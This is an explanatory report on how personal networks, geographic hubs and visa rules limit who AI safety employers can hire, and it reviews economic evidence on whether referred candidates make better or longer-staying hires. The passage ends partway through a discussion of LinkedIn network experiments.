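# Network hiring, geographic concentration and visa limits in AI safety recruitment

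## What keeps a qualified person out of the hiring pool?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, treat this as the simplest account of the field but argue that it does not fit how many of its researchers and organisations think and talk about their work, so the field's borders are open to dispute. Most of the employers in this report focus on the most capable general-purpose systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks from those systems into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include people losing control of a system; and systemic risks, such as labour market disruption.

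In AI safety, technical researchers test what AI systems can do and study how to make them behave as their developers intend. Governance staff work on laws, standards and company policies. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and recruitment, and "fieldbuilders" run the courses, events and training programmes that bring new people in. The field is young and small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

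Five kinds of employer hire for this work. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers alongside the staff who build their models. Research nonprofits include Redwood Research, FAR.AI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help. Think tanks such as GovAI, with offices in London and Washington DC, study how governments and companies should manage AI. Funders pay for much of the nonprofit work, and the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was set up in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Who can be hired depends partly on the kind of employer, because some nonprofits can use a US visa route that is closed to most companies, and governments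 reserve some posts for particular nationalities.

Employers in this field report that they cannot find enough staff, yet they turn away most of their applicants. According to 80,000 Hours, this can happen because only a small fraction of applicants have what an employer is looking for, those few tend to receive several offers, and the employer may end up hiring nobody, especially for a senior post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, locates the shortage mainly among senior researchers who can supervise others, experienced operations managers and people who know the field well. The people employers need are therefore, at least in part, different from the people they reject. Many rejected applicants may lack the skills, so rejections alone are not enough to conclude that employers are missing good candidates. Rejections also don't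 account for capable people who never applied.

### The effective hiring pool

An employer chooses from a much smaller group than everyone who could do the job. Its effective hiring pool is the qualified people it would hear of, could place where the job is, and could lawfully employ. These three conditions have little to do with ability.

A qualified person stays out of the hiring pool if the employer never hears of them. A public advertisement lets strangers apply, but only if they see it, and they have nobody to vouch for them. Besides the skills for the job, many employers look for what people in the field call "context", meaning familiarity with the ideas, people and organisations of AI safety. People usually pick up context from others who have it, so it is hard to separate from having the right contacts.

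Many employers want staff in a particular office for some or all of the week, but a qualified candidate may be unable to move for reasons no employer can fix, such as a partner's career or a parent who needs care. A foreign candidate also needs permission to work in the country where the job is based, or the employer needs a lawful way to pay them while they work from their own country.

These conditions overlap, which affects what any remedy can achieve. Suppose 1,000 people could do a certain job well and half of them meet each condition. If the conditions were independent, 125 people would meet all three. If the same 500 people met every condition, the pool would hold 500. In practice the overlap is probably large, because a researcher who already lives in Berkeley is likely to know people at several employers and to have the right to work in the United States. People outside the pool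 therefore tend to fail more than one condition, and a remedy for one can leave another in place. For example, a visa offer doesn't help an engineer if the employer has never heard of them, and a manager who cannot leave Denver gains little from a personal recommendation.

### How the field came to be close-knit and clustered

The field's reliance on personal ties and its concentration in a few cities both grew out of its early history. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) dates the start of formal work on the subject to the 2000s, when a few research centres and online communities did much of the thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, at first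 for three years, and it lasted until 2024. The online history *Deep Learning Revolution (2012-2020)* records that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind, London's main AI company, in that city in 2010. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

Few academics took the subject seriously in those years, so newcomers mostly found it through the community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of that community, lists careers advice and web forums among the main ways the community's ideas spread. Funding also came from a small group. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early organisations.

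Later organisations often grew out of existing ones and settled beside them. Redwood Research set up a shared office in Berkeley called Constellation, where people from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked. METR began as a project of ARC, and ARC shares an office with METR and Redwood. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff are often close friends, former colleagues or couples. According to the article, these ties help people collaborate quickly and are unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade, but they could lead to groupthink. They also affect recruitment, because a person who works in one of these offices can hear about vacancies and become a familiar face without trying.

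A hub is a city with many AI safety employers and shared offices. The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington DC. The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* adds Oxford and names several North American cities, including Denver, that have many technology workers but no hub.

### Two applicants and the stages of hiring

Two hypothetical people are each qualified for the job they want and would do it well. The first is a software engineer in Nairobi, a Kenyan citizen who builds testing tools for machine-learning systems and has studied AI safety through online courses. The second is an operations manager in Denver, a US citizen in his forties who has helped a software company grow from thirty staff to three hundred. His wife works in the city and their two children go to school there.

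Employers often start hiring before they advertise a post. They ask staff and contacts for referrals, which are recommendations of candidates by people the employer already knows. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist*, a 2026 advertisement for a recruiter, lists contacting "referral sources and referred candidates" among the duties. Sometimes the employer holds a closed round, in which it approaches a few chosen people and never advertises the post. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", whereas someone familiar is much easier to assess.

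Neither the manager nor the engineer hears about a closed hiring round. The manager has a wide professional network, but it consists of people in Denver's software business. The engineer can at least apply for a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term programme in which newcomers work under an experienced mentor, usually for some months. The manager may be worse placed, because most fellowships select for research skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections look like the most promising way for generalists like him to get a job. Some employers do look for people they don't already know. As of 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Expression of Interest* described staff attending conferences in Latin America and India to meet potential candidates, and calling individuals from underrepresented backgrounds about open roles.

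Suppose a suitable job is advertised and both apply. The application form usually asks for a CV and a few short written answers, which can reveal a lack of context. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says that growing organisations need experienced managers who also have "deep AI safety knowledge and motivation". The Denver manager has plenty of experience but has only recently begun to read about AI safety.

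The form may also cover location and work permission. According to METR's 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, technical staff work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and applicants should say in the application if this is a constraint. A similar rule in an operations job would rule out the manager. The engineer would gladly move but has no right to work in the United States, so it is encouraging for her that METR expects to be able to sponsor a visa for the role. METR also tells people to apply even if their background does not seem a perfect match, because it would rather read more applications than miss someone. The advertisement doesn't specify how much a declared constraint counts against an applicant. Many people in the manager's position will read the office requirement and close the page without applying, so the employer will have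 no record of them.

Distance matters less during the tests and interviews. Anthropic holds all its interviews by video and can fit them to different time zones, according to *Shape how AI meets the world*, and GovAI expects to use a paid remote test followed by an interview. GovAI also checks references for everyone it interviews. A hiring manager is less likely to know how much weight to give a reference from a former boss in Nairobi than an equally warm one from a researcher in Berkeley.

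The candidate may then have to travel for a work trial, a paid period lasting hours to weeks in which the candidate does the job before the employer decides. METR's *Careers* lists an in-person trial of about two days as a possible last step. ARC holds a one-day interview at its office. FAR.AI's trial can last up to a week, although its advertisement *Research Scientist* offers to look for another way to test people who cannot take part. For the manager, two days in Berkeley means a short flight and two days of leave, but a full week is harder to explain to his current employer. The engineer needs a visa before she can visit the United States. METR reimburses travel and lodging and pays for the trial, "subject to visa and other restrictions", so her nationality can affect the process well before anyone discusses a contract.

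At the offer stage, the employer must decide where the engineer will work and on what legal basis. To bring her to the United States, it would have to sponsor her visa, which means formally supporting it and taking on the fees and legal duties involved. The main US work visa for graduate-level jobs, the H-1B, has a yearly limit for most employers. Universities and qualifying nonprofit or government research bodies are cap-exempt, so they may file H-1B petitions outside that limit. The O-1 visa has no yearly limit, but applicants must document extraordinary ability. Employers willing to sponsor a visa do not always succeed. Anthropic, for example, sponsors foreign staff but warns that it cannot do so successfully in every case.

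The engineer could also stay in Nairobi. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries, on contract or through an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone in their own country on behalf of an organisation with no office there. The manager needs no visa for an American job, but whether he can take one depends on how often he must appear in person. Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices, and some who live far away come in for one week a month. A family in Denver might manage that schedule but could not manage three days every week in Berkeley.

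In Britain their positions can be reversed. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* promises visa sponsorship for technical jobs and accepts almost all nationalities, so the engineer could apply. Non-technical jobs fall under the civil service nationality rules, which admit citizens of Commonwealth countries such as Kenya. The American manager does not qualify unless he meets some other criterion, such as permanent residence in the UK. Commonwealth citizenship does not itself give someone the right to work in the UK, however. The Civil Service Fast Stream's *Nationality Requirements*, for a graduate recruitment scheme, accept Commonwealth nationals only if they already have that right. Some AISI posts also require security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and neither candidate has ever lived there.

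## How much AI safety hiring runs through personal contacts?

The Denver manager and the Nairobi engineer cannot apply for jobs they never hear about, so their prospects depend partly on what share of jobs employers fill without advertising. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that share. The percentages people in the field quote are impressions, and the closest thing to a measurement covers candidates rather than hires. Interviews with employers are better evidence that personal contacts matter a great deal, but they don't provide a percentage.

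The estimates below mostly cover unadvertised jobs, which don't always go to personal contacts. A headhunter may fill one with a stranger, for example. The estimates also leave out any help that contacts give in open rounds, where a former colleague of the hiring manager may get the job.

### Estimates and the nearest measurement

The best-known estimate comes from a fieldbuilder who has talked to dozens of experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety. The fieldbuilder guessed that people get as many as 30–50% of paid roles outside open hiring rounds, but said the exact figure is hard to know. The range includes closed rounds, volunteer work that becomes paid, and small contracts that start with a meeting at a conference and lead to a job. It also includes people who raise money for their own projects. Counting these projects raises the share, but nobody else could have applied for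 them, so they aren't evidence of how employers fill vacancies.

A commenter who connects experienced lobbyists with organisations in the field agreed and split the figure by seniority, estimating that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires happen without a public posting. The two estimates are compatible, since rates of 80% and 20% give an overall share between 30% and 50% if senior jobs make up between a sixth and a half of all hires. But the commenter was replying to the fieldbuilder, so the agreement is weak extra evidence. Both were writing about "the movement", which seems to include effective altruism, whose members look for the most effective ways to help others and have close ties to AI safety.

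Two career changers later asked senior staff at no more than seven AI safety organisations how they hire for operations and management jobs. Four named a personal connection as the most common channel, and all but one of the others implied it. Typically, staff approached someone they already knew, followed a departing employee's recommendation, or turned to an acquaintance from a conference. Some had tried open hiring rounds but received few applications, or applications from people who lacked context. This direct testimony from employers is better evidence than a guess about the whole field, but the sample is small and consists mostly of governance and fieldbuilding organisations. The interviewers also acknowledged that their own trouble finding work inclined them to see a problem.

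80,000 Hours has come closest to measuring how much hiring runs through contacts. According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, it asked 91 organisations how useful its job board was for finding candidates. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, people who applied through the board made up around 20.8% of top candidates. Some of the other 79% will have seen the job on the employer's own website or another board, rather than hearing of it through contacts. The survey also included employers outside AI safety, and top candidates are not necessarily hired.

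### Why employers prefer people they know

The most detailed account of employers' reasoning comes from MATS, which runs an AI safety research fellowship. Its staff held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical work, with fewer on governance. MATS calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

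According to MATS, employers found direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, more persuasive than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS traces this to a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few junior colleagues before the quality of the work suffers. Extra funding does not change that limit. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they fear a bad hire because it would take up their senior staff's scarce time.

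Publications and job interviews are a poor guide to how much supervision someone needs. A paper with five authors doesn't show who had the ideas or who needed constant help, but a colleague who worked on the project will know. The employer also has to know how to interpret the colleague's praise. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted what MATS calls a calibrated reference, which comes from someone whose standards the employer already knows, so the engineer's former boss in Nairobi cannot give her one.

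MATS has a stake in this conclusion, since its fellows leave with a mentor who can vouch for them. It also picked the organisations, and those it knows best may rely on contacts more than others. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits what senior staff told the two career changers. It would also apply in an open hiring round, where hundreds of strangers can apply and the employer can still choose the applicant a colleague has worked with.

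Outsiders don't see some jobs because companies fill them internally rather than through personal contacts. MATS found that AI companies rely heavily on internal hiring for the engineers who build safety methods into their products, because existing staff already know the company's systems. Even excellent contacts may not improve an outsider's chances of getting one of these jobs.

A hiring manager at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, was more optimistic in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). The manager, who had applied to several AI safety organisations the year before without receiving an offer and had since run between 70 and 100 interviews for Apollo, argued that a social network "helps a bit" but does not make up for weak skills, and that most organisations in the field hire on merit. The manager advised applicants to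 complete a project close to the work they want and publish the code. Several people had approached the manager with jobs or projects after reading the manager's blog posts, so visible work can sometimes replace an introduction.

This is useful evidence about technical interviews, from someone who has been on both sides of them. It is weaker evidence about the hiring pool, because an interview can be fair even if many qualified people never hear of the job. The manager also often knew the person who got the job instead, which suggests that the group of candidates was small. Employers seem to value both public work and personal contacts. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 people who run organisations in the field, respondents urged job seekers to publish their work. The resulting advice also included attending events and getting to know people, especially in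 Washington DC.

### How employers find candidates without advertising

An open round takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to read every application and run the tests, interviews and work trials. A manager who thinks the field is so small that they already know most of the eligible people may expect a closed round to reach the same result with less work. That belief is hard to check, because the manager doesn't know how many eligible people they haven't heard of.

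One AI safety nonprofit's internal hiring advice explains how to find candidates without relying on an advertisement. Staff start with their own networks, then ask well-connected people for names. The advice recommends doing this on a call or over coffee, because people asked by email rarely stop to think. It also recommends asking about a particular skill. According to the advice, asking which of someone's former colleagues is best at choosing research questions produces better names than asking for the best risk researcher they know, which is too vague. Staff then ask each person named for further names, even if that person doesn't want the job. Its writer had doubted that this would work but went on to have many useful calls with people who had no wish to move.

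The reason for all this effort is a belief that the best candidates won't apply on their own. Impact Ops, a company that recruits for AI safety nonprofits, makes the same assumption. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, describes a "thin, relationship-driven talent pool" in which most strong candidates are not looking for work. If that is right, advertising alone would miss most of them, and approaching people directly would improve the field of candidates. A chain of recommendations can also reach well beyond an employer's own friends, but it is unlikely to reach the Denver manager, because nobody in the chain has worked with him.

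Employers also ask other organisations for shortlists. The *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* includes participants and applicants from GovAI's fellowship, candidates from the course provider BlueDot Impact, and attendees of effective altruism conferences. It also suggests asking an employer that recently filled a similar job for the names of its top applicants. High Impact Professionals has built a directory of candidates whom employers liked but didn't hire. Employers send these candidates a private link, and the candidates decide whether to join. By 2025 the directory held more than 200 people from over 40 organisations. It helps people who have no contacts, but only if they have already done well in a hiring round.

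#### Headhunting

Since 2025 the headhunting service at 80,000 Hours has helped place more than 40 people, according to De Santis, who works there. A hiring manager describes the job, an AI system searches a database of over 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines the results. In the second quarter of 2026 the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, or about eleven times per search.

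The service estimates a one in six chance that the person who gets a job is on its list. According to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement, about half of the people hired for these roles were never in the database, and for the highest-priority searches the share is closer to two thirds. The advertisement doesn't specify where employers found them. Some may have been personal contacts and others may have applied through a job posting, so the figures don't show how much hiring runs through contacts. But the database, which has 16,000 people, omits many of those employers hire.

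Headhunting can also reduce an employer's dependence on its own contacts. In the last quarter of 2025, the service counted 647 cases in which a hiring manager approached someone they had not previously been aware of. The count covers approaches rather than hires, but it shows that employers can reach strangers without advertising a role. The Denver manager could make himself visible to headhunters by using the organisation's career services, as long as his record contained enough detail for them to see that he suited a role.

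#### Referral bonuses, new organisations and informal work

Some employers pay for recommendations. In autumn 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire on its technical AI safety team, which makes grants to researchers. It later changed its name to Coefficient Giving and offered the same reward when hiring recruiters. Both jobs were also open to public applications. The bonus gives people a reason to suggest candidates who might not have applied, although they will mostly think of people they know. Economists have run experiments on whether referred candidates turn out to be better employees.

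The recruiters had to find people to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving sometimes decides that the field needs a certain project, looks for a suitable founder and persuades that person to accept its funding. It calls this "active grantmaking" and wants to do much more of it. No job board would list these positions, because the organisation does not exist until someone agrees to lead it. The route is still partly open to strangers, because people who want to start something can send Coefficient Giving a short expression of interest.

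Other jobs begin as informal work. An organisation starts paying a volunteer who has become useful, or someone meets an employer at a conference, does a small contract well and receives a job offer. This works much like a long work trial, and it gives the employer the direct experience of a candidate that MATS's interviewees valued. But candidates have to be close enough to hear that help is needed, and they must often be able to work for little or no pay at first.

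### Why job-board data cannot settle the question

One fieldbuilder analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The analysis was designed to find out which skills employers ask for, and it found that 43% of the postings called for research skills and about 24% for policy skills. It can't show how much hiring runs through personal contacts, because the data leaves out jobs filled through closed rounds and doesn't record whether an advertised job went to a friend of the team or a stranger.

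The missing jobs probably skew senior. The analyst expected senior and leadership posts to be heavily underrepresented, and 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives a similar warning. Employers often told the organisation that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, yet it found few advertisements for them. Anyone judging demand from the board would therefore tend to underestimate the need for experienced staff like the Denver manager.

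The same data still allow a rough check of the claim that more than 80% of senior hires are unadvertised. The analysis counted 349 postings for leadership jobs, such as director and department head. If those were only a fifth of the total, employers would have filled about 1,750 leadership jobs in three years. That looks too high for a field that 80,000 Hours estimated had more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the board also lists jobs at large technology companies and government bodies that may fall outside that estimate, and some advertisements never lead to a hire. But it suggests that the 80% figure, if it is accurate at all, applies to a narrower group of employers, probably the small nonprofits closest to the community.

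Collecting advertisements directly from employers does not solve the problem either. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), eight AI safety organisations had 69 open roles on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, while about 46% had an explicitly senior title, so employers evidently advertise some senior jobs. The compilers believe that many more go unposted, but a count of advertisements cannot test that belief. To measure the share of hiring that runs through personal contacts, someone would have to ask a representative group of recent hires how they heard about their jobs, whether the employer had advertised them, and whether they already knew anyone there.

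### Screening for context in open rounds

Insiders can have an advantage even when an employer advertises. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which belongs to a neighbouring field, published data on 12 roles it recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022, which attracted an average of 54 applications each. For its main hiring rounds, the organisation did a lot of outreach and encouraged people to apply, and it allowed some applicants to skip stages. Its examples of applications obviously below a reasonable standard were incomplete forms, gratuitous spelling mistakes and a lack of familiarity with effective altruism, so an outsider could be rejected for not knowing the movement.

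Context in AI safety extends to the community's history and to ideas such as "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI might advance from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The fieldbuilder who made the 30–50% estimate describes a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and was baffled by a first-round rejection. After attending an effective altruism conference, the applicant felt the reason was obvious. One anecdote cannot establish why Open Philanthropy rejected the applicant, but it shows that people who lack this context may not realize it is required.

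Recruiters can easily mistake knowledge of the field for commitment to it. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended events, joined programmes and learned the vocabulary. Someone in a shared office in Berkeley hears about the events and programmes, and learns the vocabulary, over lunch. The Denver manager may worry about the risks just as much, but he has had fewer chances to learn how others in the field talk about them.

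A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group replied that applicants don't need this kind of insider knowledge. The manager had deliberately tried to hire from outside the community and did not mind whether applicants knew its language, people or events. It mattered that they cared about having an impact, had thought seriously about the risks from AI, and accepted that very capable systems might arrive fairly soon. For example, an applicant should understand the idea of rapid AI development but need not know the phrase "takeoff speed". The manager also thought that people enjoy using insider terms, even where ordinary words would do, because it marks them as members of a group.

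This approach would admit more outsiders, though it would still exclude people who could do the work but disagree about the danger from AI. Excluding them may be reasonable when the job is to set an organisation's strategy, but it is harder to justify when hiring an accountant. The manager warned applicants not to assume that other employers think the same way.

The faster newcomers can learn context, the more an employer loses by screening for it. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship could be enough for talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience. Some of the senior staff who answered the two career changers also believed that a competent senior professional could learn within weeks what most operations and management jobs require. Another fieldbuilder doubted this, unless the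 newcomer had a lot of individual mentoring. An Open Philanthropy staff member pointed out that a senior grantmaker needs to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing approaches to AI safety, and what other funders are doing, which can take much longer to learn than the main ideas.

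## Do referred candidates make better hires, and whom do referrals leave out?

An employer who picks an applicant because a colleague has worked with them assumes that the colleague knows something the CV and interviews do not show. Nobody appears to have tested this experimentally in AI safety, but labour economists have studied it elsewhere, mostly in routine jobs such as call-centre and supermarket work. Their findings bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that referred people do better work, that they stay longer, and that they cost less to find. The evidence for longer stays is more consistent than the evidence for better work.

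### What a recommendation can reveal

A referrer who has seen the candidate at work knows things that a CV rarely shows. Referrers also have a reason to recommend only people who will do well, because an employee whose friend does poor work loses reputation and will find it harder to get the next friend an interview. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, describe an earlier experiment in which people recommended better workers when their own pay depended on how those workers performed.

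A referral may provide some information even if the referrer has never seen the candidate work, because able people tend to know other able people. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) summarises a model that the economist James Montgomery built on this idea in 1991. In Montgomery's model, employers have a reason to hire people their productive staff know. Referred workers earn more as a result, and workers without referrals are less productive on average.

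### How referrals shut out equally able people

Bolte and colleagues show that people without connections can be at a disadvantage even if they are just as able as everyone else. In their model, each employer has one worker about to retire, who recommends someone from the next generation. People mostly recommend others from their own group, such as those of the same ethnicity, gender or income level. The employer learns how good the recommended person is and hires them only if they are better than the worker it would expect to get from the general pool of applicants.

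Suppose 1,000 candidates have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, averaging 50, and half of them receive one referral each. The remaining pool contains the 500 people without a referral and the referred people whom an employer has already assessed and rejected, who bring the pool's average ability down to about 41. Employers therefore accept any referred candidate who scores above 41, and those hired average about 71. An employer comparing its staff would conclude that referred people are far better, although both groups of 500 started with the same average.

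People without contacts miss the early chance at a job, and employers then treat them like candidates somebody has turned down. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the slang for a bad used car. According to Bolte and colleagues, some of this disadvantage would remain even if employers could judge strangers perfectly, because employers can only look at a few people and look at referred candidates more often.

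Employers also lose when the employees making referrals have the same friends. Ten employees with separate circles of friends may recommend ten different people, while ten with the same friends might recommend only four. Their employers then miss some very able candidates, and the four who were recommended receive several offers and can ask for more money. Overlapping recommendations may partly explain why strong applicants in AI safety tend to receive several offers, but a real shortage of skills would produce the same pattern.

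The model also implies a simple remedy. If employers or job boards could identify the applicants who have never had a referral, they would stop confusing these applicants with people others had rejected. In the example above, applicants who have never had a referral average 50 rather than 41. No AI safety organisation has ever assessed the Nairobi engineer, for instance, so her lack of a referral reveals very little about her ability.

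A push to hire from an excluded group can also have lasting effects in the model, because the new staff then recommend people they know. One hire in Nairobi could lead an employer to several more candidates there.

### Do referred people do better work?

Employers cannot easily tell from their own records whether referred candidates make better hires, because the records cover only the people they hired. An employer who trusts referrals may accept a referred candidate with a weaker CV. Referred and unreferred staff could then perform equally well, even though the referrals were informative. This may be why earlier studies conflict. One found that referred call-centre workers did better than their colleagues, and another found that referred bank tellers did worse.

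Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by hiring nearly everyone themselves. In 2013 they ran three experiments on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. They hired experienced workers in the Philippines for low-paid administrative tasks and asked them to recommend up to three others. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of other Filipino workers to apply, and hired everyone who asked for $3 an hour or less. The experiments covered 1,266 people, according to *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

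In one experiment, workers answered questions about a table of airline flights every other day for 12 days. Some referrers received daily reports on the person they had recommended and had reason to think their own promotion depended on the results, while the others never saw the results. Even without reports, referred workers were 13 percentage points more likely than unreferred workers to submit work on a given day. The reports made no significant difference. A referrer's reputation may affect whom they recommend, but in this experiment it did not make the recommended person work harder.

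Four months later, the economists offered the same people a job at an apparently unrelated firm where none of the referrers worked. Referred workers submitted work on 76% of days, and unreferred workers were 11 percentage points less likely to submit work on a given day. Adjusting for the experience, ratings and qualifications on their CVs did not shrink the gap. In the flight task, a referral helped predict performance on the last day even after the economists accounted for the first five days of work. Recommendations therefore contained information that an employer could not have got from a CV or even a short trial.

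Referrals were still a weak predictor of how any one person would perform. In the second job, whether someone had been referred explained just over 1% of the variation in whether they submitted work. The difference in accuracy between referred and non-referred workers was small and not statistically significant, so referrals mostly predicted diligence.

Pallais and Sands also simulated whom a normal employer would have hired if it had taken the most promising half of the applicants for the flight task. An employer who saw only CVs would have hired 39% of the unreferred applicants, and its hires would have submitted work 78.5% of the time. If it had also known who was referred, it would have hired 9% of the unreferred applicants, and the submission rate would have risen to 79.1%. The employer would have gained almost nothing by rejecting so many more unreferred applicants. An employer with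 harder jobs to fill, or one that hires one applicant in a hundred, might gain more.

The value of a referral depends heavily on who makes it. High performers recommended people who did well, but those recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than people with no referral. Referrers who knew a candidate well tended to choose people who looked less impressive on paper but did better than their CVs suggested. These results support the employers in the MATS interviews who trust a recommendation only when they know the referrer's standards.

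Referred people may also do better because they work with someone they know. In the third experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service advertisement, with each partner given different instructions about what it should contain. Referred workers did substantially better with the person who had recommended them than with somebody else's referrer. An employer gets this benefit only if the referred worker and the referrer work together.

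Results are more mixed in personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred and unreferred staff had similar productivity on most measures, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred staff at the high-tech firms produced more patents. The patents are the closest evidence to research work, but the records cover only people the firms hired, and a patent count is a poor measure of whether a safety researcher has chosen an important problem.

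### Do they stay longer?

At the same nine firms, referred staff were substantially less likely to quit. On oDesk, 82% of referred workers in the second job wanted to continue when it ended, 20 percentage points more than among unreferred workers.

*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on the subject, which randomly divided the 238 stores of an eastern European supermarket chain into five groups for 13 months. One group changed nothing, and another invited staff to recommend people but paid them nothing. The other three also paid bonuses of €50, €90 or €120. Staff received €15 of the bonus when the person they recommended started work, and the rest if both of them stayed for five months.

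Referred workers were 45% less likely to leave in a given month than similar colleagues. But the experiment produced only 85 referred hires, and the bonus gave them and their friends a reason to stay for five months. After that, the difference was 28% and no longer statistically significant.

Larger bonuses brought in more people, but the retention advantage was smaller. Workers referred for €50 were 85% less likely than unreferred colleagues to leave in a given month, while those referred for €120 were only 35% less likely. Friebel and colleagues explain that a bigger reward makes people willing to recommend friends who suit the job less well. The $5,000 that Coefficient Giving has offered for referrals could have the same effect. However, the supermarket chain hired 97% of the people its staff recommended. An employer that gives referred candidates the same tests as everyone else would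 probably lose some time assessing unsuitable candidates rather than make bad hires.

The supermarkets' referral programme helped mainly by reducing turnover among staff who had not been referred. Stores with the programme had about 15% lower staff turnover overall, and turnover fell even in stores where nobody recommended anyone. Surveys suggested that staff felt respected because the company had asked them to help with hiring. If that explanation is right, an AI safety employer could get some of the same benefit by involving its staff in an open hiring round, without favouring their friends. The effect would probably be smaller, because the supermarkets had been losing about 60% of their staff a year and so had a lot of room to improve.

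### Is hiring through referrals cheaper?

Referred people are easier to recruit. On oDesk, 68% of the referred workers invited to the first jobs applied, compared with 6% of the random sample. In the later experiment, 68% of referred workers accepted the offer and 51% of the others did, although differences in their earlier experience explained most of that gap. The supermarket chain hired 85 of its 88 referred applicants but only about one in five of the rest, so managers rejected far fewer people per hire among referred applicants than among others.

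The saving from the referred workers themselves can still be small. The supermarket programme cut labour costs by up to 2.8%, but about 95% of that saving came from unreferred staff staying longer. The direct saving was therefore at most about 0.14% of labour costs.

Referrals also filled only 5% of the jobs, even with the largest bonus, and asking for recommendations without paying produced none. Staff may have hesitated to recommend a job that people in the country found unattractive. When the chain extended the programme to its logistics and food production jobs, which people liked better, the share of new staff hired through referrals was about three times as large. AI safety jobs attract many applicants, so employers may find it easier to get recommendations without paying a bonus.

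Word of mouth was more common than formal recommendations. In a survey during the experiment, 27% of recently hired supermarket workers said they had heard about the job from a friend or relative at the company, though that person had not necessarily vouched for them. An employee can mention a vacancy with little effort or risk, whereas a formal recommendation puts their judgement on record.

These figures exclude the value of good candidates the employer never found. A closed round can take half as much staff time as an open one and still be the worse choice if the open round would have led to a much better hire.

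### Which contacts lead to jobs?

Supermarket staff tended to recommend people like themselves. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2018), in an earlier draft of *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, reported that referred workers were 2.8 years younger than other new staff and 10 percentage points more likely to be women, in stores where women and young people were already overrepresented. The referral programme raised the share of women among new staff by 4 percentage points.

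Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, found the opposite effect in a male-dominated job. Referrals put women at a disadvantage in the recruitment of survey interviewers in Malawi. Across these studies, referrals favour whichever group already has more of the jobs. In AI safety, that group would be people who have worked in the main hubs or attended the same fellowships.

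People outside that group may still hear about jobs through distant acquaintances. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that such "weak ties" are especially useful because close friends mostly know the same things. Later studies of online networks seemed to contradict this, since people more often ended up working at the same company as a close contact. But close friends tend to have similar skills and careers, so they might have joined the same company anyway.

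LinkedIn's experiments could separate these explanations. Between 2015 and 2019 the company randomly varied the new contacts that its "People You May Know" feature suggested to more than 20 million members. Some members therefore gained a larger number of distant acquaintances than others, for reasons unrelated to their careers. The researchers counted a connection as leading to a job if, at least a year after the two people connected, one of them joined a company where the other already worked.

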